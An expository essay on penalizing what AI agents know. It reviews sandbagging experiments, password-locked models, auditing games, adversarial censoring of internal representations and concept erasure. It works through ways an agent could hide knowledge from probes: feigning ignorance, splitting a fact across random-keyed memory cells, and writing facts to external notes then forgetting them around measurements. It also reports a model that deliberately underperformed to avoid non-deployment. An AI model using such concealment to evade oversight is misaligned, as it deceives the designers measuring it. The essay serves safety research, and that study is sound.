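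Flint raised another difficulty in his reply to the reader. An AI that is deceiving people, he wrote, may be willing to lose money now so that they think it isn't very intelligent, and then turn on them later. His general point about deception also applies to the example. If keeping its knowledge secret is worth V future points to the agent, it will bet honestly only if 0.8s is greater than 0.42 + V. If V is 10, the stake has to be more than 13 points. Designers who don't know V can't tell from a refusal whether the agent is ignorant or is hiding its knowledge for a later gain. Bets should work better on an agent that cares only about its present score, because V is then zero.

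### Models told to underperform

Experiments on language models have tested parts of this reasoning, but none used a knowledge penalty, and in most of them the researchers told or trained the model to underperform.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an early example, a 2024 experiment in which van der Weij and colleagues instructed a model to give a wrong answer whenever the right one might provide dangerous information. The model did so, though it readily gave the right answers under other instructions. The models could also underperform on dangerous subjects while keeping their general performance. This selectivity matters for a knowledge penalty because an agent that feigned ignorance of everything would also lose its task reward. The experiment shows that the models could hide an ability when instructed to, but not whether they would choose to.

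*Lessons from a Chimp* also describes a study in which the model had a reason to underperform but was not told to. The experimenters gave it the goal of advancing mathematical research and told it they would not deploy it if it answered more than half of the questions correctly. It scored lower than it did without that warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Of these experiments, this is the closest to an agent under a knowledge penalty, because the model also stood to lose by giving right answers. However, the experimenters supplied both the goal and the threat, and the model stated its plan openly.

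*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test of whether a model's beliefs about oversight affect its willingness to sandbag. The researchers instruct the model to underperform covertly on tests of dangerous abilities. They also tell it that it has answered ten questions correctly so far, and that any model that answers more than ten correctly will have its ability to carry out sabotage removed. They then train the model on synthetic documents that strengthen its belief in effective oversight and look for a drop in its performance. A drop would reveal a disposition to sandbag, but only in a model that they had told to do so.

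So none of these models hid an ability unless the experiment told it to or gave it a reason to. This offers little reassurance about an agent under a knowledge penalty, because the penalty itself would give the agent a reason to hide what it knows.

### Models trained to underperform

To find out how well a test recovers hidden ability, researchers need to know how much ability the model is hiding. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained capable models to imitate much weaker ones unless a password appeared in the prompt. The password let them measure a model's full performance, which they then tried to recover without it.

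Their most successful method was fine-tuning, or training the model further on examples of good answers. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematical problems, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions on academic subjects required a few hundred. Examples from one subject also often restored performance in others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password. Lower-quality examples, written by a weaker model, recovered less.

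Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which they had no good answers to show the model and could only reward its successful attempts. This recovered most of the ability in coding but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated such a weak model that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward. In a smaller experiment, models that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that learned it afterwards.

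In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) added an opponent, a red team that prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, hid abilities behind a password. The other three were honest, but the red team had altered them to look suspicious, for example by making one overuse double negatives. A blue team had to find the models that were hiding abilities without knowing how the red team had trained each model. It could also study a small model it knew was honest.

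In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could question the models and examine their internal states, but could not train them. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It rightly suspected Oak, but wrongly suspected all three honest models and recommended Cedar as the only model fit to deploy.

Cedar is a practical case of the imitation argument. The red team trained Cedar, a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), to reproduce the probabilities that a model with 8 billion gave to each next piece of text. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, Cedar correctly counted 11 with the password. Without it, Cedar made the sort of mistake the small model made and counted 8. The blue team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's answers and put the chance that it was sandbagging at 25 percent. Yew, one of the honest models,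 was a copy of the small model, padded to appear larger. The blue team put the chance that Yew was sandbagging at 95 percent, partly because it expected better answers from a larger model.

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It fine-tuned them on one correct answer from a stronger model and measured how much they improved. Cedar improved so much that the team correctly identified it as a sandbagger. The team also cleared one of the honest models, but it now wrongly cleared Oak, and it classified two of the five models correctly in total.

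Oak hid only its skill at computer-security challenges, and the team ran out of time to train it on those. Training it on other tasks had revealed nothing. When the researchers later fine-tuned Oak on a single security example, its score rose by about 35 percentage points. But the password raised it by only 13 points, so most of that increase was not hidden ability. One of the honest models also gained 10 points on difficult science questions after seeing one example. Improvement after training therefore does not prove sandbagging.

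The study used one blue team and two sandbaggers built from the same original model, so we can't infer from its results how often such methods would succeed in general. Taylor and colleagues also note that their models had learned directly when and how to underperform. A model that had to work this out for itself might reveal its plan in its reasoning, or it might adapt to the auditors and be harder to catch. They thought models of late 2025 probably couldn't sandbag undetectably without specific training, but they offered no strong assurance of this.

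They also warn that developers could cause sandbagging by accident. For example, shallow attempts to remove a dangerous ability may only stop a model from showing it. A penalty that lowers an agent's score for correct answers might have the same effect.

### Recovering knowledge without catching the agent

Detecting sandbagging means deciding whether a model is holding something back, while eliciting an ability only means getting the model to perform at its best, regardless of why it performed badly before. Elicitation is often easier because a false alarm does no harm when the aim is to find out what the model can do. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that, for now, developers focus on removing any sandbagging by training the model further on the task they are testing.

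Researchers have also tried to elicit hidden abilities by changing a model's internal workings. Adding random noise about doubled the scores of models that researchers had merely *told* to underperform, but it improved the scores of the auditing game's trained sandbaggers by only about 9 percent on average where they were hiding ability and 4 percent where they weren't. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports better results from adjusting a model's internal states toward an honest reference. This worked as well as fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models, but it was less reliable when a general reasoning model had to write code. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) finds that groups of components inside a model work together less closely when it is sandbagging,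 and proposes using this as a signal for recovering ability. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) notes that its own internal method is limited in practice because it requires access to the model's weights, and anyone with that access can already fine-tune the model.

Fine-tuning avoids the imitation argument because it rewards the model for revealing what it knows. To apply this to a knowledge penalty, designers could copy the agent, train the copy to answer accurately without any penalty, and take K from the copy's answers. The original agent would then gain nothing by feigning ignorance, provided the training brought out the copy's knowledge. A copy that cared about the original's future score might still resist the training. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model could perform well only when it recognizes that it is in training. It could also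 fail so consistently under reinforcement learning that there are no good answers to reward.

The fine-tuning examples could also teach the copy something the original didn't know. If the target subject contains many facts, designers can train the copy on some and test it on the rest. They might need a lot of examples, because multiple-choice questions, the task most like a test of factual knowledge, needed far more than coding did. Training on one task may also fail to reveal an ability that the model hides only in another, as Oak showed. If the target is a single fact, such as whether there is a piano in the basement, an example that gives the answer makes the test useless, because the copy will then know the answer even if the original didn't.

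## Can knowledge be read from an agent's internal states?

Testing an agent's knowledge with questions, bets or further training depends on how the agent responds. Flint hoped to find a definition of knowledge that would let him look directly at an AI's internals instead. In a neural network, the internal state at any moment is a long list of numbers, and a representation probe can search those numbers for the target fact whatever the agent says. But a knowledge penalty makes the probe's result part of the training score, so training can change the numbers as well as the agent's answers.

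### Training a network to erase a fact

*Censoring out-of-domain representations*, a forum post from a MIRI workshop, proposes using this effect for safety. An AI given a task in a limited domain might find a solution outside it, such as altering its own sensors instead of the object it was supposed to change, or manipulating the people around it. Designers can't easily forbid every action outside a domain they can't define exactly, so the post suggests making sure that the AI doesn't "know too much" about anything outside that domain. For example, the AI might play text adventure games while understanding human psychology no better than a simple language model does, or do chemistry inside a sealed box without learning much about the world outside, including its own hardware.

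Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, had developed the method to remove sensitive information, such as details that identify a person. Two networks train together. The main network turns each input into an internal state, which it uses for its task. The other network, the adversary, learns to predict the sensitive information from that same state. After each attempt, the training procedure calculates a gradient, which shows how to adjust each parameter to reduce the adversary's error. The procedure adjusts the adversary's parameters accordingly. When the gradient reaches the main network, the procedure reverses its sign, so the main network's parameters change in a way that increases the adversary's error.

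When Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested this method, they used a weight λ to set the strength of the reversal. The main network then minimizes

L_task − λL_adv

where L_task is its own error and L_adv is the adversary's. This is a knowledge penalty in different notation, although these researchers were training classifiers and not agents. If the target is an evenly balanced yes-or-no fact and the adversary's error is its logarithmic loss, K can be 1 − L_adv, as it was for the prediction probe. If R is −L_task, then R − λK equals −L_task + λL_adv − λ. The last term is a constant, so the network that minimizes the expression above also maximizes R − λK.

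*Censoring out-of-domain representations* adds an allowance for harmless knowledge. Without it, a game-playing AI would lose points for understanding that a character who has been robbed will probably be angry. The designers choose a simple model they already consider safe and penalize the AI only for information beyond what that model has. If the safe model's state lets the adversary reduce its loss by 0.2 bits and the AI's state lets it reduce the loss by 0.3, K is 0.1. However, if K compares only the two totals, the AI could fill the 0.2-bit allowance with different, more useful facts about people than the safe model has.

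A commenter on the post objected that unless the adversary has a very specific definition of what lies outside the domain, training will find whichever solution does best at the task without triggering that particular adversary. Writers on AI safety call this a *nearest unblocked strategy*, meaning that when designers block one route to a goal, the system takes the closest route left open. For example, an adversary that looks for predictions of people's conversations might miss knowledge of how to flatter them.

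According to the reply, the method isn't robust to extremely capable systems. It makes learning about outside affairs look less promising to the agent but doesn't rule it out. In the sealed-box example, the agent would still have a strong incentive to learn obvious facts about things just outside the box, and a weaker one for distant things. In terms of the earlier rule, the adversary raises the cost of concealment, c, by an amount that depends on how well it reads the agent's state.

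Another commenter thought that designers should list the permitted subjects rather than the forbidden ones. They would first build a censor that could erase everything the agent knows, for instance by training the agent until its output looked like random bits. They would then prevent the censor from using anything relevant to the permitted domain, so that it couldn't erase the agent's knowledge of that domain. The commenter suggested a test on a translation system that learns from examples pairing language A with B and B with C, and can then translate between A and C without having seen an example. Researchers could block translation from A to C and check whether translation from C to A disappears too.

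With a list of permitted subjects, designers wouldn't have to foresee every dangerous one. But the commenter acknowledged that the examples used to define the permitted domain might make it too wide or too narrow. The censor also can't erase knowledge it can't read, whichever kind of list it uses.

### A reader with unlimited power

An agent can't lower mutual information by changing its code, as in the earlier case of the memory cell that always held the wrong answer. The general reason is a theorem called the data processing inequality. If M is the agent's memory, X is the target fact and t is any calculation performed on the memory, then

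I(t(M);X) ≤ I(M;X)

Calculation can lose information about the fact but can't add any, so t(M) contains no more of this information than M does. If t is a code that the agent can undo, the reverse is also true, because decoding is a calculation that turns t(M) back into M. M and t(M) therefore contain the same amount of information about the fact, so encoding M hides none of it.

Designers would find this measure very hard to use. It describes how the memory and the fact vary together, so designers can't calculate it from a single run. They would have to run the agent many times, with a piano in the basement on only some runs. Twenty memory cells that each hold 0 or 1 have more than a million possible patterns, so hardly any pattern would occur twice in a thousand runs. A table listing each run's pattern and whether there was a piano would then seem to show that the memory predicts the piano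 perfectly, even if the cells held pure noise.

More sophisticated estimators have their own problems. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, point out that one of them can't give an estimate above the logarithm of the number of samples in each batch, which is 8 bits for a batch of 256. The variance of another grows at least exponentially with the true mutual information.

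Even a perfect estimate would count things that few people would call knowledge. In Flint's example, light bouncing off people strikes a rock and disturbs electrons on its surface, so the rock carries a lot of information about human affairs. Counting only digital states, the zeros and ones in a computer, would exclude the rock, but a video camera that records constantly would then count as having more knowledge than a person, who is much better at building models and acting on them.

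Flint also imagines a go-kart that drives straight until it hits a wall, corrects its course a little and carries on, while recording all its sensor data on a hard drive. This go-kart has more mutual information with the track than one that anticipates the turns, although it never uses the recorded data.

One of Flint's readers accepted all these results and argued that the rock does contain knowledge of human affairs if we describe it in enough physical detail. Flint replied that he was looking for information ready for use. He would worry more about a robot vacuum cleaner that understood people's psychology than about one that had only recorded videos of them.

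A penalty on mutual information would treat recordings the same as an understanding of what they show. A vacuum cleaner that needs its camera to get around would be penalized for footage it can't interpret, and if the designers made an allowance for that footage, they might also permit real understanding. The footage still poses a risk, because it contains information the machine could use to build a model of human psychology if it analyzed the footage later.

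### What a limited reader can use

Xu and colleagues start from the example of an opponent's encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because a reader with unlimited computing power could break the code. But someone who can't break it learns almost nothing. They therefore define *usable information* relative to a class of readers, V, which might contain every linear formula, or every neural network of a certain size. In the notation used above,

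I_V(M→X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X|M)

H_V(X) is the smallest average logarithmic loss that any reader in V can achieve without seeing the memory, and H_V(X|M) is the smallest that any reader in V can achieve after seeing it. If V contains every possible reader, H_V(X) − H_V(X|M) equals the mutual information between X and M.

Usable information describes an ideal representation probe, because the reader must report probabilities and the designers keep the best score in the class V. Xu and colleagues show that, under some assumptions, researchers who censor a network with an adversary are minimizing usable information, with the adversary's design determining V. They also prove that designers can estimate usable information reliably if V is simple enough. For a typical class, the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so four times as many examples halve it.

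An experiment by Xu and colleagues with videos of moving digits shows that how much information can be extracted from data depends on the reader. In one version, each of the 20 frames follows from the others by fixed rules, so every pair of frames has the same mutual information. A neural network with limited power still predicts a nearby frame better than a distant one, and Xu and colleagues could use this difference to recover the order of frames fewer than nine steps apart.

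Because usable information depends on the reader, an agent could hold the target fact in a form that the probe can't use, score zero on K, and decode the fact after the measurement. Calculation can't increase mutual information, but it can increase usable information, as decrypting a message does. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) similarly notes that a highly nonlinear encoding in a neural network may carry a lot of total information but little that a linear reader can use.

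Designers could respond by choosing a more powerful class of probes. But a probe that could work out human psychology from raw video would find it in the vacuum cleaner's recordings, even if the vacuum cleaner couldn't work it out itself. A reader of Flint's go-kart example similarly pointed out that a map and a hard drive full of sensor data may both determine the shape of a track, but the data needs much more calculation before anyone can steer by it.

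A reasonable compromise would be to make the probe about as powerful as the rest of the agent. If the agent's next action depends on the target fact, and its measured state contains everything it uses to choose that action, then some calculation on that state must recover information about the fact, because the agent performs one. A class of probes that includes this calculation will give a reading above zero. Designers would still have to find the calculation by training the probe, and an agent that can reason for a long time may do much more calculation than any practical probe.

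Usable information could also improve the allowance for harmless knowledge. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* describes a conditional version, which counts only what a reader can learn from one variable beyond what a second variable provides. If designers used the safe model's state as the second variable, an agent would lose points for any fact about people that the safe model lacked, so it could no longer exchange one set of facts for a more useful set of the same size without penalty.

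### A fact in two pieces

Each part of a memory can have zero mutual information with a fact even when the whole memory determines that fact. Let X be 1 if there is a piano in the basement and 0 if there isn't, with both equally likely. The agent flips a fair coin and stores the result, Q (0 or 1), as a key. It also stores S, which is 1 if X and Q differ and 0 if they match. The four combinations of X and Q are equally likely.

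| Piano (X) | Key (Q) | Stored bit (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who reads only the key learns nothing about the piano, because the key is a coin flip. Someone who reads only the stored bit also learns nothing. When S is 1, for example, there is a piano in one of the two possible cases and no piano in the other. But anyone who reads both can tell at once, because there is a piano exactly when they differ. In symbols,

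I(X;Q) = 0, I(X;S) = 0, and I(X;Q,S) = 1 bit

So measuring each cell separately and adding up the results gives zero bits, even though the agent has the whole fact. This works only if the key is random. If Q were always 1, S would be the reverse of X, and S alone would carry the full bit.

A probe that reads both cells may also fail. A linear probe multiplies each cell by a fixed weight, adds the results and turns the total into a probability. Here each cell averages ½ whether or not there is a piano, so under the logarithmic rule the probe can't do better than always reporting 50 percent, and its usable information is zero. A probe that can also multiply the two cells recovers the fact exactly, since X = S + Q − 2SQ.

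Most modern probes can learn to multiply two numbers, so two cells wouldn't protect the fact for long. But the agent could use more keys to spread the fact across more cells, and a probe would then need all of them. Among 300 cells there are 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million sets of three. A neural network must learn the right combination from a limited number of examples, though it doesn't have to check each one.

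This example shows what a measure can miss, but it doesn't establish how often training would produce such a code. The problem is worst when the designers can't see one of the pieces. If the key is somewhere they don't inspect, the mutual information between the fact and everything they do inspect is exactly zero, so improving the probe won't help.

### When a fresh probe reads the same states

Elazar and Goldberg tested whether information is gone when an adversary fails to recover it. They trained small networks to predict whether a Twitter message was positive or negative, or whether it mentioned another user. They also trained an adversary to recover the writer's race, gender or age group from the network's internal state. The race labels were estimated from the writer's language and location. Each attribute was split evenly between two groups, so guessing would be right half the time.

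In the test of race and sentiment, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50 percent and stayed there, as intended. Elazar and Goldberg then stopped training the main network and trained a fresh classifier on its internal states. The fresh classifier had the same design and used the same data as the adversary, but it was right 56 percent of the time at a point where the adversary was right 49 percent of the time. Its accuracy was 59.7 percent on messages not used in the training.

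The table gives the fresh classifier's accuracy with and without censoring, and the main network's accuracy at its own task.

| Task and hidden attribute | Recovery without censoring | Recovery with censoring | Task accuracy without censoring | Task accuracy with censoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% | 64.7% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
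| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% | 72.5% |

For race and sentiment, the method removed most of the information this classifier could use, as accuracy fell from 64.5 percent (about 0.06 bits per message) to 56 percent (about 0.01 bits). The results for gender and age hardly changed. In every case the adversary scored about 50 percent, which would have given a K of roughly zero.

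Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary. For race and sentiment, raising λ from 1 to 3 made the leak worse, and the fresh classifier was right 60.2 percent of the time. At λ = 5 the main network did no better than chance at its task. Larger adversaries helped with some attributes but not others. Five adversaries at once reduced the fresh classifier's accuracy to 54.8 percent, but with ten the main network could no longer learn its task. They concluded that the adversary's score during training "cannot be trusted" and that researchers should check it with a separately trained classifier.

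Elazar and Goldberg found that when the classifiers consistently recovered a writer's race from a message, the message tended to contain rarer words. They suggest that the network had seen these words too seldom for training to remove their association with race. The networks had no plan to hide anything, and the leak may have been ordinary incomplete erasure. That is a milder problem than a secret code, but it shows that a K of zero can be wrong even when nothing in the system benefits from the error.

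The fresh classifier had the same design as the adversary. Xu and colleagues also tested other designs, on three datasets common in fairness research. Censoring usually worked against the kind of network used in training, but other kinds could extract more of the censored information.

### Erasure with a guarantee

Training an adversary takes many steps and may stop too early. *LEACE* (2023), by Belrose and colleagues, replaces it with a formula that removes everything a linear reader could use. For a yes-or-no fact, the version that has access to the correct answers changes each internal state M to

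M′ = M − (μ₁ − μ₀)(X − p)

where μ₁ is the average state when the fact is true, μ₀ is the average when it is false, and p is how often it is true. Suppose one number in the agent's state averages 3 when there is a piano and 1 when there isn't, and the two cases are equally common. The formula subtracts 1 from the number in the piano cases and adds 1 in the others, so that both groups average 2. No linear reader can then predict the piano with a smaller expected logarithmic loss than it would have if it ignored the number.

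The ordinary version learns its correction from labelled examples and can then apply it to states where nobody knows the answer. According to *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026), it chooses the valid correction that distorts the state least. For a yes-or-no fact, it removes at most one direction from the state, so most of the agent's other information remains.

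This correction doesn't remove the fact in two pieces. The key and the stored bit already have the same averages whether or not there is a piano, so *LEACE* would leave both cells unchanged, and a reader who compared them would still learn whether there is a piano. The guarantee has limits even for linear readers. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative when the averages are equal, if the test is how well the score ranks pairs of cases.

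*Erasing the Wrong Thing* also distinguishes erasing a fact overall from erasing it within each class of the agent's task. Suppose we replace the random key with the robot's current task, so that Q is 1 on delivery rounds and 0 on cleaning rounds. Across all the rounds together, the stored bit gives no information about the piano, but on delivery rounds alone it reveals the answer every time. A probe that pools all the rounds would therefore fail to detect the fact, which would make it seem erased.

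Researchers have since tried to protect against nonlinear readers. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) says that such readers can still recover a concept after linear erasure, and describes nonlinear erasure as "largely an open problem". It tries to solve this by matching the distributions of the internal states, not only their averages. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, remove a concept gradually and record how much usefulness the states lose along the way. They report better results than earlier methods, especially on states from more capable models, where different concepts are more separate. If that pattern holds, erasing a subject may reduce the states' usefulness less as models improve.

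Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, offer a guarantee against nonlinear readers as well. Their method compresses the internal state into a code that should contain everything except the concept, then rebuilds the original state from the code and the concept. They prove, under stated assumptions, that if the reconstruction is perfect and the code is statistically independent of the concept, no nonlinear reader can recover the concept from the erased state. They also prove weaker results about what survives when the reconstruction is imperfect.

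This independence has to hold for all possible cases, though, and designers only have a sample. The theorem gives them a goal, but to check whether they have met it, they must still either estimate mutual information or try several readings and see whether they all fail. Much of this research also involves editing the states of a model that has finished training. If the agent keeps learning under a knowledge penalty after the erasure, it may encode the fact again in another form.

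### Auditing with a probe and training against it

Elazar and Goldberg used two networks of the same design. They used the output of one, the adversary, to change the main network, and used the other, a fresh classifier, only to audit the result. The fresh classifier found information that the adversary had missed.

Suppose designers train 100 agents without a penalty. Ninety learn the target fact in a form that the designers' probe can read, nine never learn it, and one happens to store it in a form that the probe can't read. If the designers use the probe only to audit the finished agents, they reject the ninety. One of the remaining ten knows the fact, so the audit has raised the proportion of agents with undetected knowledge from 1 percent to 10 percent without creating any more of them.

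If the designers instead train the agents against the probe, all ninety open learners come under pressure to change. Some will lose the fact, and others may keep it in a form that the probe misses. If a third of the ninety keep it that way, 31 of the 100 agents now hide the fact, and the probe can't distinguish them from agents that don't know it. These numbers are invented, and the real proportion would depend on how the burden of hiding the fact compares with its value. Whatever the proportion, a penalty differs in kind from an audit because it influences which agents training produces, whereas an audit can only select from agents that training has already produced.

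A penalty based on a representation probe is a problem for Flint's hope of looking directly at an AI's internals. An agent's internal states are more reliable evidence than its answers as long as its score doesn't depend on how those states look to the designers, but the penalty makes its score depend on how they look.

Designers could use one probe for the penalty and keep others for audits. The audit probes should differ in design from the penalty probe, since a network that hides information from one kind of probe may still reveal it to another. Designers should also train the audit probes from scratch, on states that the penalty never used. If an audit probe finds the information, it is present in the states, although a powerful probe may have done most of the computation needed to extract it. The information may also be present even if every audit probe fails to find it.

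The audits also become less independent each time the designers act on the results. If an audit finds the fact and the designers add its probe to the penalty, they need a new probe for the next audit. If they instead discard the agent and adjust the training until a later agent passes, they are still selecting for agents whose knowledge the audit can't detect, though more slowly than a gradient would.

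## Does an agent still know what it has written down or can look up?

A probe can find a fact only in the states that designers give it to read. An agent with a notebook, a folder of files or a search engine can leave the fact there and look it up when it becomes useful. *Externalized knowledge* is information that an agent keeps outside the part of itself that designers measure but can still use when it acts. The *measurement boundary* separates what a knowledge measure covers from what it leaves out. Philosophers have argued since the 1990s about where to draw such a line for humans.

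### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, compare two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook that he always carries, so he looks up the address and goes there too. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers think the same is true of Otto before he opens the notebook, because his notes do for him what her memory does for her. They also imagine a Twin Otto, physically identical to Otto, who once wrote "51st Street" by mistake and so goes to 51st Street. The only relevant difference between the two men is in their notebooks.

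Clark and Chalmers don't count everything a person could look up as a belief. Otto's notebook qualifies because he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can easily get at the information, and automatically accepts what he reads. He also consciously accepted each entry in the past and wrote it down for that reason, but they call this condition arguable, since people might acquire some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them. A guidebook he consulted once would not qualify. The Internet probably wouldn't either, unless the person is unusually reliant on it, skilled with it and trusting of it. They answer the objection that a thief could take the notebook by pointing out that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain.

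*Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa's reply to Clark, opens with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is to infer that a thing is part of a mind from its close connection to one. The neurons that make a muscle contract are connected to the muscle, but they aren't part of it. Adams and Aizawa want a theory of what makes a process cognitive, though they admit that psychology has no well-established one. They propose that cognitive states must involve content that, unlike the meaning of a written word, doesn't depend on social convention.

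The dispute is unresolved. Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, and in 2017 Piredda was still defending the extended mind, in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, against critics who thought it logically possible but not actual.

Designers who want to penalize knowledge can't wait for this dispute to be settled, and settling it wouldn't help them much. Everyone in the dispute agrees that Otto gets to the museum. Similarly, if an agent in the two-box example has a note that gives the prize's location, it reads the note and finds the prize whichever side is right. If Clark and Chalmers are right, the agent knows the location before it reads the note, so a K of zero is too low. If Adams and Aizawa are right, the agent doesn't know it yet, and the zero is accurate.

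The conditions that Clark and Chalmers list would also make a poor boundary for measuring what an agent knows. An agent that checked each note against other evidence before trusting it would fail the condition of automatic acceptance and so escape the penalty, but it would find the prize about as often. The conditions are meant to explain when we should speak of belief, and were not designed for an agent that gains by narrowly failing to meet them.

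### Between writing and reading

Suppose the agent passes the two boxes in the morning, while they are open, and sees which one holds the prize. It writes the location on a slip of paper and then deletes the location from its memory. In the afternoon, after someone has closed the boxes, it may open one. The table traces a run in which the prize is on the left. The bits measure how much the memory and the note reveal about the location across many runs, half with the prize on the left and half with it on the right.

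| Step | Agent's memory | Note | Bits in memory | Bits in memory and note together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Left | Blank | 1 | 1 |
| Write | Left | Left | 1 | 1 |
| Forget | No location | Left | 0 | 1 |
| Read | Left | Left | 1 | 1 |
| Act | Left | Left | 1 | 1 |

If the designers measure the agent's memory after it forgets and before it reads, K is zero. The agent then finds the prize and scores 1 with no penalty.

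In this case the information is absent from the agent's memory, whereas an agent that feigns ignorance or uses an unreadable code still has it there. Even a reader with unlimited computing power would find none. If asked where the prize is, the agent can truthfully say it doesn't know. Designers who copied the agent and trained the copy to answer accurately wouldn't learn the location either, unless they also copied the note.

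The agent does have to remember that there is a note. If it always writes the same kind of note in the same place, that memory contains no information about where the prize is. But if it wrote a note only when the prize was on the left, and remembered whether it had written one, its memory would still contain the full bit of information about the prize's location.

Designers could close the gap by measuring more often. If the location is in the agent's memory for three of the day's 100 steps, one check at a random step would catch the agent 3 percent of the time. If concealment lowers the agent's score by 0.1 points, as in the earlier example, the designers would need a penalty of more than about 13 points to deter it. Checking at every step would catch the agent as it read the note, unless a device read the note and opened the box on its behalf. But constant checks use a lot of resources,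 and they would also penalize an agent that had merely walked past an open box.

If designers add up the readings over the day, an agent that remembers the location for 100 steps has a total about 33 times as high as one that remembers it for three, which gives the agent another reason to write things down and forget them. Using the day's highest reading instead avoids this, because forgetting sooner doesn't lower it.

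### Agents that use the world as memory

Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train agents that store facts outside themselves. In *Learning Policies with External Memory* (1999), Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling trained agents that had no memory of their own and chose each action from what they could currently observe. Each agent could see one external bit and set it to 1 or 0. The researchers compare this to tying a string around a finger, or putting a book by the door to avoid forgetting it.

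In one of their tasks, a cart has to drive along a track from an unloading point to a loading point and back. It can't see whether it is loaded, and the places in between look the same in both directions, so what it sees there can't tell it whether to go right or left. It uses the external bit to keep track. The cart sets the bit to 1 at the unloading point and drives right while the bit is 1. At the loading point it clears the bit and then drives left.

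Peshkin and colleagues ran two learning algorithms 50 times each on the version with five locations, with 1,000 trials per run. Most runs reached the best possible trip of nine steps and stayed there, though a few later got worse. A probe of the trained cart's rules could have found "if the bit is 1, go right", but not whether the cart was loaded at that moment. That information was only in the external bit and, briefly, in what the cart observed.

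Agents don't always learn this trick so easily. *The act of remembering* (2020) tested two other algorithms with a one-bit memory on a task in which the agent had to keep track of whether gravity was on. Neither learned to use the bit consistently. This is partly because an agent can change the bit at any time, regardless of what has happened, so the bit has no settled meaning during training. A penalized agent that had to discover note-taking from scratch might therefore fail, and its cost of concealment, c, would be high.

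Peshkin's agents had a bit that the researchers had built for them. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, asked whether an ordinary environment could serve the same purpose. They define an *artifact* as an observation that guarantees some different observation came before it. In their example, Alice folds the corner of a page when she stops reading. When she later sees the folded page, she can be certain she saw it unfolded earlier, so she doesn't need to remember that.

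Their main theorem concerns an agent's history H, the record of what it has observed and done. If H contains m observations, including an artifact and the earlier observation it guarantees, then a history H′ with only m − 1 observations predicts the next observation, O, just as well:

I(O;H) = I(O;H′)

To get H′, remove the earlier observation and keep the artifact. By a standard rule for adding up information,

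I(O;H) = I(O;H′) + I(O;removed observation | H′)

The last term is the information that the removed observation adds to H′. It is zero because H′ still contains the artifact, which determines what was removed. This requires the artifact to determine both that the earlier observation happened and when. If several artifacts guarantee different observations, the agent can drop one observation for each artifact.

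Martin and colleagues then trained agents to find a goal on a 13 × 13 grid. Each cell displayed a faint, distinct pattern of black and white pixels. The agent saw the patterns around its cell, but not the goal or the walls, and earned 1 point each time it reached the goal. In some versions, the researchers drew a path on the floor. They measured an agent's capacity by the number of weights (adjustable numbers) it had for each action, and ran every combination thirty times from different random starting weights.

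The table gives average total reward for the simpler of their two kinds of agent, which adds up weighted pixels.

| What the agent could see | 16 weights | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Path 8 steps too long | 553 | 2,655 | 8,896 | 8,874 | 9,258 |
| Misleading path | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
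| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| Landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
| Its own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

An agent with 16 weights per action and a visible shortest path earned more than three times as much as one with 64 weights per action and no path. The small agent couldn't have learned a full map, because telling all 169 cells apart by their patterns would take 169 weights per action. It could instead rely on a few pixels that indicated which way the path ran. Martin and colleagues say that an agent externalizes memory when it does at least as well with an artifact as a larger agent of the same design does without one. By this definition, the small agent had moved at most 48 weights' worth of memory per action into its environment.

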